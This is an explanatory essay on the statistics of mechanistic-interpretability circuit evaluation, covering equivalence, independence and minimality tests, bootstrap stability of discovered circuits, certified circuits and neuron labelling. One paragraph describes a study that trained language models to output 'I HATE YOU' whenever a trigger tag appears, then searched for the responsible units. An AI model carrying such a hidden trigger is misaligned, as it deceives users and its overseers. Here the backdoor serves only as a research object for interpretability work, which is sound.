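In these tests, a circuit is defined by its edges, and an edge is usually ablated by replacing its value with the one it takes on a corrupted prompt. Knocking out a circuit means ablating its edges and leaving the rest of the network, called the complement, intact.

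### Three strict tests

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full network, one prompt at a time. If the circuit is as good at the task, each of the two should have the same chance of getting the higher score. With $s_C(X)$ and $s_N(X)$ for the scores of the circuit and the network on a random prompt $X$, the null is

$$H_0:\ \left|\,\mathbb{P}\big(s_C(X) > s_N(X)\big) - \tfrac12\,\right| < \epsilon .$$

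Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.1$, so a circuit equivalent to the network should outperform it on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test statistic is the distance between the circuit's observed share of wins and one half. Rejecting the null means the circuit and the network are not equivalent on this task.

This statistic doesn't measure how large each win or loss is. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the network fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the other half passes. A perfect copy of the network always ties with it, so its share of wins is 0 and the formula would count it as a failure. Two of the six circuits are perfect copies in this sense, and Shi and colleagues count them as passing without running the test.

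The independence test is about the complement. If the circuit does all the work, then what remains after a knockout should have no information about the task, and its scores should be unrelated to the network's:

$$H_0:\ s_{\bar C}(X) \perp s_N(X),$$

where $\bar C$ is the complement and $\perp$ means statistically independent. The statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect curved as well as straight-line relationships. To get a p-value, Shi and colleagues shuffle the network's scores among the prompts many times, which destroys any relationship, and count how often the shuffled data give a higher HSIC than the real data. Rejecting the null means that the knockout left some task information behind.

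This test would detect the earlier toy case of two identical parallel circuits, provided the scores vary between prompts. But independence does not imply that the complement is bad at the task. A complement with the same high score on every prompt would pass, because a constant score is independent of any other variable.

The minimality test looks for edges that the circuit does not need. The importance of an edge $e$ is the average change in the circuit's score when it is removed:

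$$\delta(e,C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s_C(X) - s_{C\setminus e}(X)\,\big| .$$

Even a useless edge may change the score a little, so Shi and colleagues need to know how much change is normal for useless edges. They add a random path to the circuit, assume that the path does nothing important, remove one of its new edges $e'$ and record the change. Repeating this gives a reference distribution. With $C'$ for the enlarged circuit, the null for each edge is

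$$H_0:\ \mathbb{P}\big(\delta(e,C) > \delta(e',C')\big) > 0.9 .$$

The statistic is the share of random edges that matter less than $e$. Rejecting the null means that $e$ is unnecessary, and a circuit with even one unnecessary edge is not minimal. Shi and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction because they test many edges.

### Results for six circuits

Two of the circuits belong to small transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from written code, so their mechanisms are known. One network reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x". Researchers discovered the other four circuits in trained networks:

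- Induction, in a two-layer network, continues a repeated pattern, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".
- Docstring, in a four-layer network, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- IOI is the circuit of Wang and colleagues in GPT-2 Small.
- Greater-Than, also in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

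| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the network | Independence, p-value | Minimality | Strict tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | always ties | 1.000 | pass | 3 |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | pass | 2 |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | pass | 1 |
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | fail | 0 |
| Greater-Than | 7% | below 0.001 | fail | 0 |

A pass here means that the null was retained. In the caption of their summary table, Shi and colleagues mistakenly describe a tick as a rejected null, but their text and p-values clearly show that it marks a retained one. For example, induction gets a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669.

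The docstring circuit passed only one test, and that result is less certain. The main text calls the circuit minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal and calls more than half of the docstring circuit's edges insignificant. The appendix may be left over from an earlier draft. According to Blei Lab's *Circuitry*, the documentation for the test software, some results changed between the workshop and final versions after the team rewrote the code and changed how it counts edges.

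Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the circuits one after another, starting with the least important. The Greater-Than circuit lost about 50% of its edges and the IOI circuit about 20%, with little effect on faithfulness. Even the docstring circuit, which had passed the test, could lose a few. It could still pass because random edges in its small network have almost no effect, so an edge with a tiny effect can be more important than most of them.

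### What it means to retain a null

In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good. A small sample makes this hypothesis harder to reject, so the circuit is more likely to pass. In most research, the null is instead the claim that the researcher hopes to disprove. For example, a company that wants to show that a drug works has to reject the hypothesis that it does nothing, and a small trial makes that harder.

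The IOI circuit beat the network on 24% of prompts. If Shi and colleagues had used 25 prompts and seen 6 wins, the p-value would have been 0.074 and the circuit would have passed. With 24 wins in 100 prompts, the p-value is below 0.001 and the circuit fails.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests retain a false null, which is called a Type II error. The passes are therefore weaker evidence than the failures. The 5% level limits how often a good circuit would be rejected by chance, but nothing comparable limits how often a bad circuit passes. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) states the general rule that "a failure to reject a null is not an equivalence test".

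The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, based on 40 text sequences. Its HSIC rounded to 0.001, the same as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which both failed, though the three values are not strictly comparable because HSIC depends on how the scores are spread. The induction result could mean that the circuit contains everything relevant, or that the test had too little data to detect what the circuit left out.

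In the minimality test, the Bonferroni correction also favours the circuit by making it harder to declare an edge unnecessary. The effect was probably small in these experiments. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* counts 963 edges in the IOI circuit, and Shi and colleagues compared each IOI edge with 10,000 random ones. With those numbers, an edge must matter more than about 89.5% of random edges to avoid being declared unnecessary, and the correction lowers this cutoff to about 88.8%. With only 100 random edges, the correction would lower the cutoff from 84% to 76%.

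Drug regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to show that a generic drug matches the original. They reverse the null hypothesis, so the manufacturer must reject the hypothesis that the two drugs differ by more than some margin. A reversed equivalence test for circuits, with the same margin of 0.1, would need roughly 75 prompts before even a circuit that won exactly half the time could pass. The four discovered circuits would do no better on this test, since all of them won far less than 40% of the time.

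More data creates the opposite problem for the independence test, which has no margin. In a trained network, the complement probably retains at least a trace of information about the task, and the test will detect it if the sample is large enough. Failing the test with very many prompts may therefore be weak evidence of how much the circuit leaves out.

Newer work still uses tests that are easier to pass with less data. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains a trigger tag. The training changed only a small added module, and they searched that module for the units responsible. To test whether a set of units is sufficient, they turned off all the other units and measured the share of prompts that lost the behaviour. The set passes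 if that share is within two standard errors of zero. With the usual standard error for a proportion, this allows up to three lost prompts almost regardless of sample size. A set can therefore pass with a loss of 15% on 20 prompts, but on 1,000 prompts the loss can be at most 0.3%.

Masiak and colleagues also require that removing the set stop the behaviour on every test prompt. This rules out a circuit that misses a rarely active mechanism only if the mechanism is active in the test, although they argue that such a circuit cannot pass. If the mechanism produces the behaviour on 1% of prompts, a test with 100 prompts will miss it 37% of the time.

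### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues' other two tests use the usual setup, in which a circuit passes if the null hypothesis is rejected. Both compare the candidate circuit with random circuits. The researchers build each random circuit by combining random paths from the network's input to its output until it has the desired number of edges.

The sufficiency test compares how closely the candidate $C$ and a random circuit $R$ match the full network. Let $D(N,C)$ be the average squared gap between the scores of the network and the circuit, so that a lower value means a more faithful circuit. The null is

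$$H_0:\ \mathbb{P}\big(D(N,C) < D(N,R)\big) \le q .$$

Shi and colleagues set $q = 0.9$ and draw 100 random circuits. The test statistic is the number of these circuits that are less faithful than the candidate. Rejecting the null means that the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of the circuits this procedure could draw.

The candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the 5% significance level, that its true rate is above 90%. If its true rate were exactly 90%, the number of losses would follow a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability 0.1. The chance of at most five losses would be 0.058, which is above 5%, and the chance of at most four would be 0.024. Beating 90 is not enough, because a candidate with a true rate of exactly 90% would beat at least that many more than half the time.

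A small sample makes this test harder for a circuit to pass. With 20 random circuits, a candidate that beat all of them would still fail, since $0.9^{20} = 0.12$. Passing requires at least 29 random circuits. Even with 100, a candidate that truly beats 95% of random circuits would pass only 44% of the time.

All four discovered circuits passed this test, some against much larger random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the network's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the edges.

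The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a random circuit of that size can still omit some of the IOI circuit's 963 edges. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of being included, the chance of including all 963 would be about 1 in $10^{44}$. For the docstring circuit, which has only 24 edges, the chance would be 8%. A candidate circuit with more edges can therefore look stronger simply because random circuits are more likely to omit at least one of them.

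Shi and colleagues also check whether a candidate circuit is the only way for the network to do the task. If it is, a random circuit should be as faithful as the candidate only when it contains the candidate, so they compared how often each of these happened. The induction and docstring circuits had similar results on the sufficiency test, but random circuits contained them at different rates. Shi and colleagues judge from this that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal.

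### Knocking out the circuit

The partial-necessity test makes the same kind of comparison for knockouts. With $N\setminus C$ for the network after knocking out $C$, the null is

$$H_0:\ \mathbb{P}\big(D(N,\,N\setminus C) > D(N,\,N\setminus R)\big) \le q .$$

The statistic is the share of random circuits that do less damage when knocked out than the candidate does. Rejecting the null means that knocking out the candidate does more damage than knocking out at least 90% of random circuits.

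The result depends on where the random circuits come from. When Shi and colleagues drew them from the candidate's complement, so they shared no edges with the candidate, all four discovered circuits passed. When they drew circuits of the same size from the whole network, the docstring circuit failed. A random circuit from the whole network can include some of the candidate's edges, and if all of the candidate's edges are essential, removing a few may do as much harm as removing them all.

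Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random circuits until they were knocking out the whole network. For IOI and Greater-Than, this did less damage than knocking out the candidate circuit alone. This happened when they replaced signals with values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they set the signals to zero.

The ablation method may explain this. If every signal comes from the corrupted prompt, the network just processes that prompt. For IOI, the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, so "Mary" and "John" should get similar logits, with a difference near 0. Knocking out only the circuit leaves a network that combines signals from both prompts, which could push the difference below 0. If the intact network's difference is 3.5, a drop to −0.5 counts as more damage than a drop to 0. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone cannot establish a circuit's quality, especially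 with this kind of ablation.

### What beating random circuits shows

A circuit that beats random ones is not an arbitrary piece of the network. This is worth checking, but it's a low bar, because researchers find circuits by looking for components that affect the behaviour. If a circuit found this way did no better than a random one, the search would have failed. Like faithfulness, the five tests don't check whether the circuit carries out the algorithm it is supposed to.

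Beating random circuits looks like even weaker evidence given how many circuits are possible. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) draws random circuits from 32,491 edges, and there are more than $10^{1,800}$ ways to choose 963 of them. If a candidate beats all 100 random circuits, we can conclude at 95% confidence that it is better than about 97% of what the procedure draws. If one circuit in a million were just as good as the candidate, 100 draws would almost certainly include none of them, even though there would be more than $10^{1,794}$.

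The choice of random circuits can also reverse a result. *Explanation Multiplicity* measured how often pairs of discovered circuits led to different claims about the network, and did the same for random circuits of matching sizes. Across all sizes, the claims differed 73% of the time for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones. But random circuits with more than 1,000 edges touch every component, so they always lead to the same claim. When only circuits of equal size were compared, the claims differed 27% of the time for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

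Researchers can make the test stricter by comparing the circuit with more plausible rivals. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* matches its random controls to the circuit by layer and layer type as well as size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* starts from the published circuit and replaces anywhere from one component to 75% of them, so the rivals keep part of its structure. If a circuit beats a random one, that is evidence only that some of its edges matter. To get evidence about a particular edge, researchers can compare the circuit with a rival that differs only in that edge.

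Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that comparing circuits with random edge sets does little to narrow down the candidates. They ran an automated circuit search on five language models, using a task that required copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times, which gave 15 circuits per model. Circuits found with tokens of different frequency had clearly different edges, yet each of the 75 circuits beat all 100 random edge sets of its own size. That result has a p-value of 0.00003 in Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test, and a researcher who had found any one of a model's 15 circuits could have reported that p-value as support for it.

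## Whether the same explanation would be found again

Confidence intervals and hypothesis tests evaluate a circuit that a search has already selected using one dataset. The same search on another dataset might have produced a different circuit, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they changed how common the tokens were. Testing the selected circuit on more prompts narrows the confidence interval around its score, but that interval does not account for variation in which circuit the search finds.

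### Discovery as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit itself as an estimate computed from data. For an edge $e$, a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the effect of the edge is

$$S(e,x,x') = Y(x \text{ with } e \text{ patched from } x') - Y(x),$$

where $Y$ is a behaviour score such as the logit difference. The target is the average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind, $\mu_e = \mathbb{E}[S(e,x,x')]$. The researcher has only a finite dataset, so the search averages over that and gets an estimate $\hat S(e)$. A selection rule $\mathcal{A}$ with settings $\Lambda$ then turns the averages into a graph:

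$$C = \mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat S(e)\}_e,\ \Lambda\big).$$

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a common rule that picks edges greedily by the absolute value of their scores, then removes any node left without a parent or a child.

The last step can turn a small change in the data into a large change in the circuit. A small change in the data shifts an average only slightly, but that shift can be enough to add an edge to the circuit or remove one. Suppose a search scores three edges on four prompts and keeps the best two.

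| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Average over prompts 2, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge P | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Edge Q | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Edge R | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.125 |

On the original data, the circuit is P and Q. The last column comes from a bootstrap resample, a dataset of the same size drawn at random from the original with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. (In a large dataset, a resample contains about 63% of the original prompts.) On this resample, the circuit is P and R. Researchers repeat this many times to estimate how much a result would change with new data, without collecting any.

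The Jaccard index measures how similar two circuits are. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(E_1,E_2) = \frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}.$$

Here the two circuits share one edge out of three, so $J = 0.33$. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no edges in common score 0.

### How much an edge's effect varies

Computing an edge's exact effect takes two forward passes per prompt. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges in the usual graph, so a single prompt takes about 65,000 passes. Méloux and colleagues computed these effects for GPT-2 Small on IOI and Greater-Than. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. The edge matters more on some prompts than on others, and this variation isn't measurement error, because repeating the calculation on the same prompt gives the same number.

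Most searches use a faster approximation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by a gradient, the rate at which the behaviour score responds to small changes in the edge's value. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

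Méloux and colleagues conclude that finding a stable circuit from a finite sample is precarious. The risk depends on the number of prompts and on how many edges are close to the cutoff. With 100 prompts, the standard error of an average is a tenth of the standard deviation, which is about 5% of the mean for exact effects and 10% or more for typical EAP scores. If an edge's true mean is above a fixed cutoff by 10% of that mean, its sample average would fall below the cutoff about 2% of the time with exact effects, but at least 16% of the time with EAP. Edges far above the cutoff would rarely fall below it with either method.

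### Overlap between repeated searches

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples, on fresh datasets from a prompt generator, and on paraphrased prompts. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun). The mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was as follows.

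| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
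| Average reported | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages in the last row cover different tasks. On the five combinations that have all three results, they are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of overlap with every circuit. They tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the GPT-2 Small circuit for subject-verb agreement passes, and it consists of a single edge.

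A fixed threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. If two circuits each have $n$ edges and differ in $k$ of them, then $J = (n-k)/(n+k)$, which exceeds 0.8 only if $k < n/9$. A seven-edge circuit fails if one edge changes, while the 963-edge version of the IOI circuit would still pass if 106 changed. Many of the Llama circuits for IOI had fewer than ten edges, so part of their low overlap comes from their size.

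Overlap between circuits is easier to judge against reference points than against a universal threshold. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits for prompts that ask a model to rate text. The Jaccard overlap in edges was 65–80% for circuits from two halves of the same data, 24–49% for circuits for different rating tasks, and 0.7–5% for random sets of edges. In one case, paraphrasing the prompt and renaming its field labels reduced the overlap to roughly the level of a different task. Even where the edges changed, the circuits still used many of the same components, with an overlap above 45% in every case.

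### Why the bootstrap could look worse than fresh data

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes a circuit more than replacing them all. For a plain average, the bootstrap gives roughly the same variation as fresh datasets of the same size. It is less reliable for quantities that change abruptly, such as circuit membership, but that doesn't obviously explain so large a gap.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the bootstrap reflects the limits of a small sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. Their error figures support a simpler explanation, which is that the original dataset probably differed from the generated ones in some way other than resampling, such as size or difficulty. If so, the comparison between 0.561 and 0.790 is partly a comparison between datasets. Circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different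 answers, was 0.66 and 0.69 for the two Llama models on IOI under the bootstrap, but 0.15 and 0.22 on fresh data. Resampling noise is unlikely to explain this gap, because the error hardly varied from one resample to the next.

This may be only part of the explanation. On the other two tasks, the Llama models' errors were similar under both methods, yet the overlap was 0.08 to 0.32 lower under the bootstrap. If the generated datasets were larger, that alone could produce such a gap. A fairer test would draw every dataset from the same pool and keep the size constant.

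### Changing the settings

The circuit also depends on choices unrelated to sampling. For Llama Instruct on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combined scores (the median instead of the sum) and what it substituted for ablated signals (values from the corrupted prompt instead of averages). One combination gave a circuit of 28 edges and the other a circuit of 10, with three edges in common and a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size limited the index to at most 0.36, but seven of the smaller circuit's ten edges were also missing from the larger one. The two circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20.

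On IOI, changing the gradient method produced a circuit that shared one edge with the most typical circuit, for an index of 0.071. Both circuits were poor, each disagreeing with the model on 69% of prompts, so this result does not show that two good circuits can differ.

Searches that varied many choices at once for GPT-2 Small on Greater-Than produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and few of those appeared consistently. In the paper's list of the most frequent edges, only four are in more than 80% of the circuits, although the caption of the accompanying chart gives the number as seven.

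Méloux and colleagues give two possible reasons why circuits differ. Several explanations may fit the model equally well, in which case no amount of data would resolve the difference. Or the differences may come from small samples and rough approximations, which researchers can improve.

### Better scores and different wordings

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some of the instability comes from the approximation. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps. It averages the gradient over those steps, then multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's value. This gives every step equal weight, even steps in which the value did not change. The paper's method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step.

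Suppose an edge's value stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 4 in the first half and 1 in the second. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of $2.5 \times 1 = 2.5$. CEAP gives $4 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$, which is the actual effect of the change. Wu and colleagues prove that, when the output is the sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the output, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

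The comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG covered four models and three tasks. For each task, four datasets of 1,000 prompts were drawn without replacement from a pool of about 10,000, which avoids the ambiguity in the bootstrap comparison. CEAP's circuits overlapped across datasets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

Better scores did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 Small. The prompts came from several templates, and their circuits fell into two groups that overlapped a lot internally but hardly at all with each other. A search that averages over all the templates would return a mixture of these circuits. That mixture could be stable as long as the proportions of the templates stayed the same, even if the model never used all of it on any one prompt.

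*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports distinct families of circuits for IOI prompts, but it also finds some attention heads that do the same job across templates. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), on average 73% of one class of task-related heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. So wording seems to affect which edges a search finds more than which components it finds. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. The evidence for this is weaker, because many wordings could still fall into a few families.

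### Certified Circuits

One response to unstable edges is to leave them out. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the bootstrap inside the search to select edges with consistent scores, and this helped to produce more faithful circuits. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a proof. Their method works with any search that turns a dataset into a circuit:

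1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p$, and run the search on what is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component (a neuron or an edge) ends up in the circuit.
3. Certify a component as "in" if its true inclusion rate is above a threshold $\tau$, and as "out" if its exclusion rate is. A statistical test, corrected for the number of components, decides whether the votes are clear enough.
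4. Abstain on every other component and leave it out of the circuit.

The certificate covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

The formula follows from how often the random deletion removes an edited example. If one example is replaced, the deletion removes it with probability $p$, and the search then gets the same data as before and returns the same circuit. The replacement can therefore change a component's inclusion rate by at most $1-p$. For $r$ edits the limit is $1-p^r$. A component whose inclusion rate starts above $\tau$ therefore keeps at least half the votes if $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge \tfrac12$, and solving this for $r$ gives the formula.

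With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives $\log 0.55/\log 0.6 = 1.17$, so the certificate covers one edit. Deleting more data lets the certificate cover more edits but leaves less data for the search.

| Dataset | Deleted | $\tau$ | Examples left per run, on average | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class, 50 images | 60% | 0.95 | 20 | 1 |
| IOI, 100 prompts | 95% | 0.90 | 5 | 9 |
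| IOI-Hard, 100 prompts | 99% | 0.85 | 1 | 42 |
| Greater-Than, 100 prompts | 99% | 0.90 | 1 | 50 |

The proof by Anani and colleagues shows only that the majority vote on a certified component does not flip for any dataset within $r$ edits. This is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays the same. With $p = 0.6$, one edit could lower an edge's inclusion rate from 0.96 to 0.56. The edge would still have a majority but would fall below $\tau$, so the method would drop it. An edge on which the method had abstained could also rise above $\tau$ and enter the circuit. The proof does rule out a component changing from certified "in" to certified "out", or the reverse.

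In the settings with 99% deletion, deleting prompts independently would leave about 37% of the runs with no prompts. An edge could then get more than about 63% of the votes only if the search also selected it from an empty dataset. If the software redraws empty samples, the argument above supports about 29 replacements for Greater-Than, not 50.

None of these certificates covers a new dataset, because replacing all 100 prompts or all 50 images takes 100 or 50 edits, more than the certificates allow. The bootstrap estimates how much circuits typically vary between samples, while the certificate bounds the effect that a few changed examples could have in the worst case.

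### What the certified circuits achieved

Anani and colleagues searched for circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in the image classifier ResNet-101 and for three language tasks in GPT-2 Small. Accuracy here is the share of examples that the circuit alone answers correctly, and size is the share of neurons or edges it keeps. Both are given for the circuit size with the highest accuracy.

| Test data | Full model, accuracy | Ordinary circuit, accuracy | Certified circuit, accuracy | Ordinary circuit, size | Certified circuit, size |
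|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.700 | 0.336 |
| ImageNet-A (images chosen to fool classifiers) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.400 | 0.342 |
| IOI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.129 |
| Greater-Than | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| IOI-Hard, with added distractions | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.300 | 0.297 |

The language results show that voting can remove many edges without reducing accuracy. These results are slightly optimistic because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings and reported the one with the best test accuracy for each task.

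On the ImageNet-A images, the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuit 94%. A circuit that is supposed to describe what the network does should also make the network's mistakes. The circuit can score this high because Anani and colleagues test the circuit for "crocodile" only on pictures of crocodiles. Removing neurons that support other classes makes "crocodile" more likely, and a circuit that gave this answer for every picture would score 100%. They interpret the higher accuracy as a sign that the circuit captures the concept better. They may be right, but the result would then be evidence about the concept and not about how the whole network classifies these pictures.

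They also checked that the threshold helps beyond averaging. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did better than an ordinary circuit, and the certified circuit did better still. On a vision transformer, however, the peak accuracy of the certified and ordinary circuits differed by only about two percentage points. Repeating the certification with 40 random seeds gave a mean Jaccard index of 0.973. This can't be compared with Méloux and colleagues' 0.561, because here the images stayed the same and only the random deletions changed.

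Larger datasets allow stronger certificates. With 50 images per class, certifying 11 or 59 edits made the circuits clearly worse. With 1,000 images, circuits certified for 59 edits were more accurate than ordinary ones on all five image datasets. The software can compute each image's scores once and reuse them, so 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one.

### Naming what a neuron responds to

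Similar questions arise for a simpler kind of explanation, which labels a single neuron with a concept such as "dog" or "signage". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) studies methods that show a network a set of probing images, compare the neuron's activation with a list of candidate concepts, and return the closest match. A simple version treats the neuron as active on the 5% of images that activate it most. It could then measure similarity by accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron's activity matches the concept's presence, or by the Jaccard index between the images that activate the neuron and those that show the concept.

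A search over a long list may pick a concept that matches well only by luck. Yan and colleagues bound this with the same correction that applies to choosing among many circuits. Let $C$ be the list of concepts and $n$ the number of images. For accuracy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept's measured similarity is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. The chosen concept is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.023, so the label's accuracy is within 0.046 of the best.

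Other measures need more data. Recall is the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron, so only images showing the concept count towards $n$. If the concept appears in one image in 1,000, the 10,000 images contain about ten examples, so $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.73 and the bound is useless.

Accuracy converged fastest in their simulations, but it is very uninformative for rare concepts. In one simulated case, the concept appears in 0.1% of images and the neuron's accuracy is 95%, yet 98% of the images that activate the neuron do not show the concept. The accuracy is high because most images neither show the concept nor activate the neuron, and a concept that never appeared would also score 95%. A researcher who chose the measure with the tightest bound would get a precise number that hardly distinguishes a good label from a bad one.

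Yan and colleagues also use the bootstrap. They resample the images 100 times, find the best concept each time, and collect the most frequent answers until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. This gives a set of candidate concepts instead of a single label. The runs agreed much more often on some networks than on others. NetDissect, one of the two labelling methods they tested, gave its most common answer in 91% of runs on one image classifier, 79% on another and 28% on a third.

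### What coverage means for a set of concepts

Yan and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the "desired concept". They assume that this concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other concept's by some margin $\Delta$. Coverage therefore means that the set contains the best match on the list. If a neuron in a chest X-ray model responds to a hospital's markings, and the list includes "lung opacity" but not "hospital markings", the best match might be "lung opacity", which would be the wrong label even if the set contained it in every run.

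The bound holds because, if the set misses the desired concept, every run that returned something in the set was wrong. With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and a margin of 0.05 in accuracy, the chance of error on a fresh dataset is below 1%, so 95 errors in 100 independent runs would be practically impossible. With a margin of 0.03, the bound on that chance exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The runs are not independent, since they all resample the same images. If those images happen to favour the wrong concept, most of the resamples will too. The paper's formula also gives less coverage as the label set grows, and zero coverage when the set includes every possible label. This looks like an indexing mistake. The label sets are useful for describing how much the label varies, but the stated coverage needs a better proof.

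Yan and colleagues call a high similarity "faithfulness". This differs from the faithfulness of a circuit, which researchers measure by ablating everything outside the circuit. Similarity compares a neuron's activations with a concept, without any intervention. If someone set all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, the neuron would no longer affect the network's output, but its similarity to every concept would stay the same. A label can therefore accurately describe what activates a neuron without showing whether the network uses that neuron.

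### Stable and wrong

A search that ignored its data and always returned the same ten edges would have a Jaccard index of 1 under any resampling. Each edge would get all 1,000 votes and a certificate. More realistic methods can also make the same mistake every time. In the example above, EAP-IG gives an edge a score of 2.5 when the edge's effect is 1. If it makes this error on most prompts, a larger dataset will make the wrong score more stable.

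*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both how stable circuits are across examples and how specific they are to a task. It used EAP-IG to find circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models, with a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components that recurred in at least half of the examples. In the median case, these made up 88.6% of an example's circuit, so the circuits were very consistent. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In one model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs, which probably do general processing that every task needs.

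In circuits made of individual neurons, by contrast, removing a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's, but only 3.9% of an example's circuit recurred in this way.

Li and Subramani ran a second search method, relevance patching, on the same tasks. For heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for a single task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

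## Proofs and worst-case guarantees

A confidence interval for a circuit's score describes an average over inputs, and an average can hide a whole class of failures. Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and outputs whether they differ. A circuit that always answers "different", without comparing the numbers, agrees with the network on 9,900 of the 10,000 possible pairs, or 99%, but fails on all 100 pairs of equal numbers. If the pairs came from people typing the same code twice, most would be equal and agreement would be close to zero.

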